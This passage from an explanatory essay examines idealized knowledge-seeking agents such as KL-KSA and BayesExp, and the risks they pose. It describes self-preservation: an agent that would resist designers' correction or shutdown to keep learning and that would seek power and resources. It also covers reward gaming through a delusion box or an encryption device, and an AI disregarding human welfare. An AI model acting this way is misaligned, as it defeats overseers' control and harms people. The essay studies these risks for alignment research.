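With probability 1, the weight of the true environment doesn't converge to zero, so the divergence must. The agent's predictions then converge to the truth for any plan it might adopt from that point on, including plans it never adopts. The plain weights $2^{-K(\nu)}$ have infinite entropy, so this version of the argument needs a prior that falls off a little faster. Leike notes in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) that discounting is another way to keep the total finite.

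KL-KSA, like Lindley's measure, does not treat noise as information, and the reason is the same. Once every environment that still has weight gives the same odds for the screen, $\nu$ and $\xi$ agree and the divergence is zero. While the agent is still unsure of the odds, it rightly watches the screen.

It also avoids actions that lead into inescapable traps, such as a room where nothing ever changes, because it could learn nothing more there. Suppose the agent thinks it equally likely that a lever will shut it in such a room or do nothing. It gains 0.69 units of information by pulling the lever and finding out which. If the rest of the world still holds 10 units, pulling now has an expected total of $0.69 + \tfrac12 \times 10 = 5.69$, while exploring first and pulling last gives 10.69. An agent with a long enough horizon therefore leaves the lever alone until the end. However, it avoids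 only the traps it has reason to suspect.

### Small tests and large computations

Orseau and colleagues report that KL-KSA behaved as expected in a variety of toy experiments. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, ran a larger comparison in mazes on a ten-by-ten grid. The agent sees only whether each of the four neighbouring tiles is a wall. One tile dispenses reward with probability 0.75. The knowledge-seeking agents do not seek this reward, but its randomness is a source of noise.

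In one set of runs the agents knew the maze and had only to find the dispenser, after which they had nothing left to learn. The two agents that seek improbable observations stayed at the dispenser for its randomness, while KL-KSA wandered and covered slightly more of the maze. This small lead is weak evidence about curiosity, because an agent with nothing to learn was choosing its moves at random. The other set is better evidence, because the agents were also unsure of the layout, and there KL-KSA explored considerably more than the other agents. In one run it came across the dispenser early, ignored it, and had discovered over 90% of the maze by step 440.

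These were rough approximations to the ideal agents. They looked six steps ahead and judged each plan by random sampling. The method also requires the highest possible reward as an input, but $-\ln \xi(e)$ has no maximum, so Aslanides and colleagues had to choose one arbitrarily. This choice may explain some of the poor performance of the agent with this reward.

No computer could run the ideal version over all computable environments. Leike and Hutter worked out how far from computable it is for finite horizons. A program can keep improving its guess at a nearly optimal action until it settles on one, but nobody can tell from the output when it has settled. For exactly optimal behaviour, their method needs a machine that can also determine whether programs halt. They expected that no easier method exists but did not prove it.

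### How RDIA compares

RDIA and KL-KSA share their basic design. Learning is the only reward, and the agent will cross uninformative territory to reach a place where it can learn more. RDIA has no prior, so it needs special rules for zero counts. It works only in Markov environments whose states the agent can see, and it has no proof that the agent will learn its world. But RDIA ran for tens of millions of steps on the computers of 1995. The theorems about KL-KSA hold in the limit and give no estimate of how long the learning will take.

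Later authors describe the relation differently. Sun and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, credit the 1995 paper with joining information gain to reinforcement learning, "with the goal of optimizing future expected information gain", and call it a "more heuristic application" of the idea. The first description is generous, because all three 1995 rewards measure a change that has already happened, none of them uses beliefs about possible worlds, and the tabulated results don't use KL divergence. Leike and Hutter, as well as Aslanides and colleagues, trace knowledge-seeking agents to Orseau and do not cite the 1995 paper. The two designs may be separate answers to the same problem, with the later one drawing on Lindley's measure.

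### Curiosity in the service of reward

Storck and colleagues had left open how to combine exploring with collecting reward. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp, from his 2013 thesis, combines them by switching between two agents. At each step it calculates how much information the best exploratory plan would bring. If this exceeds a threshold, which falls slowly towards zero, BayesExp follows KL-KSA for long enough to cover nearly all of the discounted future. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a tolerance of 5%, that takes 29 steps. Otherwise it takes one step as AIXI would.

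This works because KL-KSA also learns to predict the results of actions it does not take. BayesExp collects reward only when there is little left to learn, when it can predict fairly well what every alternative would earn. Its bursts of exploration also become rare as less remains to be learned. Lattimore proved that the agent's average shortfall from the best possible reward tends to zero in every computable environment, including random ones, provided the planning horizon grows more slowly than time. AIXI has no such guarantee. Leike and Hutter later built a version that needs only nearly optimal plans, so a program can approach its choices in the limit. A later agent, Inq, explores with a probability that rises with the information it expects to gain, and its shortfall, not just the average shortfall, tends to zero.

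Practical systems have to approximate the beliefs as well as the plan. VIME, which Rein Houthooft and colleagues published in 2016, keeps an approximate probability distribution over the weights of a neural network that predicts the world. After each observation, it uses the KL divergence to measure how far that distribution has moved, and adds the result to the outside reward. *Sophisticated Learning*, first posted in 2023 and revised in 2025, builds learning into the plan, so that an agent choosing what to do now takes account of what it will know later. In the 2023 version, simulated agents of this kind survived 8.2% longer in early trials than agents using sophisticated inference, the planning method it extends, and 35% longer than agents using Bayes-adaptive reinforcement learning. Sophisticated inference eventually performed as well as the new method, which reached that level 40% faster.

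## What an agent that wants only knowledge would do

Most agents gather information because it helps them get something else. A poker program studies its opponent's bets to win, and BayesExp explores to collect more reward later. Such an agent stops learning when learning no longer helps it reach its goal. For KL-KSA, knowledge is the final goal, and survival, energy and other people matter only as far as they help it learn.

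### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) describe a delusion box, a device that an agent can program to alter everything it sees. At each step the agent chooses an action for the outside world and a program for the box, which turns the real observation into what the agent sees. Ring and Orseau think a capable agent in the real world would probably find some equivalent, such as reprogramming the hardware that delivers its reward.

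They asked how four idealized agents, all modelled on AIXI, would use the box. For an agent that seeks reward the answer is simple. Its reward arrives as part of its observations, so it programs the box to show the maximum reward of 1 at every step. It doesn't even have to be sure that the box exists. If it expects an average reward of $\bar r$ without the box, it will use the box at the latest when

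$$P(\text{box}) > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

With an average reward of 0.5, that means a probability above 2/3.

An agent with a goal judges from its observations whether it has reached the goal, and Ring and Orseau's version prefers to reach it quickly. If the box can fake the right observations in three steps and the real task takes ten, the agent will use the box even if it thinks the chance that the box exists is only slightly higher than 1 in 128. An agent that wants to make correct predictions will program the box to show something monotonous and never make another mistake.

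The knowledge seeker in this paper is an early version for worlds without chance. It tries to rule out as many candidate environments as possible. The box is of little use to it, because it can predict whatever it tells the box to show, and so those images rule out nothing. Once it knows its world has a box, many such worlds remain possible, and only real observations can narrow them down.

Ring and Orseau call these claims "statements" rather than theorems, and support them with "arguments". They are most cautious about the knowledge seeker, claiming only that it "will not consistently use the delusion box". This claim covers an agent that already knows what its actions will lead to, but whose score still depends on how many environments an agent without that knowledge could rule out. They expect a learning agent to end up behaving the same way. They still conclude that a knowledge-seeking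 agent may be the best basis for a general AI that can handle any kind of task.

The paper predates KL-KSA, but a standard result in information theory allows a firmer argument about that agent. Processing an observation can never make it more informative about its source. If the agent knows which program is running in the box, it sees a processed version of the real observation, so it can't learn more with the box on than with it off. It might still try the box a few times to find out how it works.

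### Can an agent fake knowledge?

Orseau made a broader claim in *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2013 interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. He argued that "knowledge cannot be faked by manipulating the environment", because an agent already knows whatever it would put there. He wasn't completely sure, but he thought knowledge-seeking might be the only non-trivial goal with this property. He also admitted that one could call his 2011 agent's attraction to noise a form of self-delusion.

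However, an agent doesn't always know what it is putting into the world. For example, it can build a machine that generates a secret, and then find out the secret. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at MIRI, raised an objection of this kind in 2009, when Schmidhuber spoke at the Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. By Yudkowsky's account, Schmidhuber proposed compression progress as the one goal to give an advanced AI. An agent that finds a new regularity in its observations can describe them more briefly, and its reward is how much shorter the description becomes. Schmidhuber argued that science and art both produce this kind of compression.

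Yudkowsky answered that there was an easier way to earn the reward. The agent could build a device that encrypts a long string of 1s with a secret key, displays the gibberish, and then reveals the key. Once the key appears, the agent can compress the gibberish into a very short description. With a million-bit string and a 128-bit key, it saves nearly a million bits, and it can start again with a new key. Yudkowsky repeated the example in a 2016 talk at Stanford, which MIRI published as *AI Alignment*.

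In *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting*, Looks (2010) credits Rayhawk with the related point that some things count as interesting by this measure but don't interest people. In *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) study how well interestingness can guide a system towards tasks and data where it will make further progress.

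Does the encryption device also defeat information gain? The calculations in the rest of this subsection don't come from Yudkowsky, Schmidhuber or Orseau.

The 1995 agent gets no sudden large reward from the device, because its table only counts how often each state followed each action. The encrypted bits look like coin tosses, so its probability estimates settle near 1/2 for each value. When the key appears, the agent adds one to a counter, as it would for any other observation, and has no way to go back and decode the earlier bits.

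RDIA has a simpler weakness, though. Its table treats every state-action pair separately, so nothing the agent learns from one coin carries over to the next. Under the absolute-change reward, toss number $c$ of a fair coin earns $1/c$ on average, except that the first toss earns nothing. A hundred tosses of one coin therefore earn about 4.2, while ten tosses each of ten new coins earn about 19.3. If a machine had a thousand settings, each with its own coin, RDIA would keep trying them long after a person had noticed that all the coins were alike.

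KL-KSA does better. Suppose it understands the encryption device and has only the key left to learn. Its total expected gain is then at most $128 \ln 2 \approx 89$ units, however long the gibberish is. As an ideal agent, it also has unlimited computing power and knows that the original string was all 1s, so it would normally work out the key long before the device revealed it.

Building more devices doesn't help it much either. If the new keys are truly random, the agent learns nothing from them about which environment it is in, just as it learns nothing from a noisy screen. If they come from a deterministic generator, it can work out the generator and predict the rest. In any case, a prior with finite entropy limits the total information the agent can expect to gain.

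This defence depends on KL-KSA's unlimited computing power. A practical agent that can't break the code might take the gibberish for noise, then revise its beliefs sharply when the key appears. If its reward measures that revision, as VIME's does, the device could still produce a large reward. Yudkowsky's objection fails against the ideal KL-KSA but remains a concern for any version someone could build.

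### Survival, resources and power

An agent that has stopped running can't learn anything. In the second half of their paper, Ring and Orseau put the agent's own program inside the world, where other things can change it. The reward seeker with a delusion box behaves like an agent whose only aim is to survive, because it already has the maximum reward and can only lose it. The knowledge seeker doesn't, since it learns nothing by merely existing. But Ring and Orseau grant that it "must still prevent the environment from modifying it", and that the threat of death makes it "somewhat more timorous".

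The agent's environment includes its designers. If they wanted to correct it or switch it off, and this would reduce what it could learn, it would have a reason to resist them. It would also have a reason to acquire more energy, computers and telescopes, because it could use them to run more experiments until it ran out of things to learn.

In *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, Hayashi and Takahashi (2025) argue for a more direct link between curiosity and power. Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions determine what happens next. An agent in a room with four doors to different places has an empowerment of $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$, and an agent in a locked cell has none. Hayashi and Takahashi study Self-AIXI, a variant of AIXI that predicts its own actions instead of searching through every plan. They argue that it maximizes empowerment, and so seeks power as a direct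 result of its curiosity as well as to secure future reward. They warn that an AI scientist that pursues truth "purely out of intellectual curiosity" might also seek power.

The argument is weaker for knowledge seekers than it looks, because curiosity and empowerment are different. Once KL-KSA knows where the four doors lead, it can learn nothing more from the room, but its empowerment there is still 1.39. Hayashi and Takahashi show that Self-AIXI's predictions of its own behaviour converge to the optimal policy, which makes their estimate of empowerment exact, but this doesn't imply that the agent moves to places where its empowerment is higher. Their paper has no experiments and assumes unlimited computing power.

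The simpler argument is enough to cause concern. A knowledge seeker would want power because power is useful for gaining knowledge, as it is for many other goals.

### When exploration is fatal

An agent may want to survive in order to learn and still die from exploring. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove a result of this kind for agents that seek reward. It rests on two assumptions:

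- The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, including those with chance. Whichever one it is in, its expected reward eventually approaches the best that is possible from its current position.
- The true environment has "No Heaven", meaning that no course of action leads to near-maximal reward forever.

Under these assumptions, any event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible, meaning that the agent no longer has recognizable, recurring opportunities to cause it with at least some fixed probability. If the event is the agent's own destruction, then the agent is either eventually destroyed or loses the ability to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because a capable agent in the real world, such as a person or an autopilot, normally has that ability.

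The proof shows that the agent must try everything over and over. Suppose it gives up on some risky action after twenty attempts. There is a computable environment that has matched the real one so far, but in which the twenty-first attempt brings maximum reward forever. An agent that is guaranteed to do well in that environment too must keep trying the action. If each attempt carries a 1% chance of destruction, the chance of surviving 500 attempts is $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.7%, and it falls towards zero as the attempts continue.

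The result is slightly weaker for agents that are optimal only on average over time, such as BayesExp. For them, destruction either happens or stops being regularly accessible. Inq has the stronger guarantee. Both BayesExp and Inq explore as KL-KSA does, and the result holds for both even without the No Heaven assumption.

One of the three researchers wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, a question that an asymptotically optimal agent would have to settle. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he could never find out.

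The theorem doesn't cover KL-KSA itself, which has no reward to optimize, and Orseau and colleagues showed that KL-KSA avoids actions that lead into inescapable traps. But this protection has limits. Take again the lever that seems equally likely to trap the agent or do nothing, and suppose that the agent has a discount factor of 0.9 and can learn $r$ units per step elsewhere. It then compares

$$\underbrace{0.69 + \tfrac12 \times 0.9 \times 10r}_{\text{pull the lever now}} \qquad\text{with}\qquad \underbrace{10r}_{\text{never pull it}}$$

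Pulling the lever is better once $r$ falls below about 0.126. (This calculation is not from either paper.) The agent leaves the lever alone while it has better things to study, and pulls it when they run low. Because the total amount to learn is finite, they must run low eventually. KL-KSA will then take the risk, unless it has already learned what the lever does some other way or can no longer reach it.

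Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving exploration to a mentor, who could be a human and who decides which risks are worth taking to gain information. Their agent, Mentee, seeks reward and uses information as a means to it. The more information Mentee expects to gain from letting the mentor choose its actions, the more likely it is to hand over control. Cohen and colleagues prove that Mentee eventually does at least as well as its mentor and that the probability of handing over control falls to zero.

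### Would it spare people?

KL-KSA's formula has no term for anyone's welfare. People matter to the agent only for what it can learn from them or with their help. It would leave them alone only if no other use of the world's resources would teach it more.

Elon Musk has argued that it is. When he introduced his AI company xAI in July 2023, he proposed making its AI "maximally curious". Fortune (2023) quoted his reason: "I think to a superintelligence, humanity is much more interesting than not humanity". (A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than any human.)

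The argument has some merit, because wiping out humanity is irreversible and an agent that avoids traps also has a reason not to destroy something it hasn't finished studying. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026, Musk said that eliminating humanity would yield only a tiny increase in the number of identical robots, while the AI would lose the chance to see how humanity develops. But he also said that an AI has to exist to understand the universe, which is the same reason Ring and Orseau's agent has for resisting modification.

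The blogger Scott Alexander replied to Musk's original plan in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023). He wrote that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, but "this rarely ends well for the ...". A curious AI might find suffering more interesting than happiness, or let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group. It might dissect a few thousand people and then study simulations instead. Even if it did find human flourishing interesting, it would eventually learn enough about it and move on. This last point fits KL-KSA closely, because the information the agent can expect to gain from any plan, including a plan to watch people, shrinks towards zero.

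In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence that cared about truth above all else would be lethal, because happy, healthy and free people are not an efficient use of resources for producing truths.

When Musk said that humans are more interesting than rocks, Dwarkesh Patel, the podcast's host, raised a similar objection, that "we're not as interesting as the thing it could turn us into". Musk's answer about identical robots doesn't address this, since an agent looking for information would have no reason to make its robots identical. It would compare humanity with the most informative thing it could make from the same materials. Musk called his hopes "only probabilities" and said he didn't expect humans to control something vastly more intelligent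 than they are.

Some objections to Musk's plan don't apply to KL-KSA. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, points out that if an AI wants to know where humanity will go, the easiest answer is "nowhere". This objection applies to an agent that wants correct predictions, because it can get them by making the world simpler. KL-KSA is rewarded for learning, and an empty world would leave it little to learn. Orseau drew the same distinction in 2013, saying that an agent that only wanted to predict its future might jump into a trap where nothing ever changes, but a knowledge seeker would see no value in that.

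Developers might not be able to choose between these kinds of curiosity. Alexander notes that training can reward an AI for behaviour that looks curious, but that many goals would produce the same behaviour. An AI that wants to know the position of every atom in the solar system might explore the moons of Neptune during training and later decide that an empty solar system is easier to know. Yudkowsky and Soares cite xAI's chatbot, Grok, as a case of a developer failing to get what it wanted. After xAI told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, it called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. This is evidence that instilling a goal is hard, but it is little evidence about how knowledge seekers would behave, because Grok doesn't choose its actions to maximize information gain.

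In an October 2026 interview with the biographer Walter Isaacson, Musk still called for building truth-seeking and curiosity into AI, so that it would value human civilization as something to study. In an interview with the magazine Tablet on 1 December, he suggested that AI could instead aim to maximize the freedom of action of humanity as a whole. Both interviews are available in Chinese in 虎嗅网's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026). The second goal would have its own problems, but it would at least give the AI a reason to care about people after it had finished learning from them.
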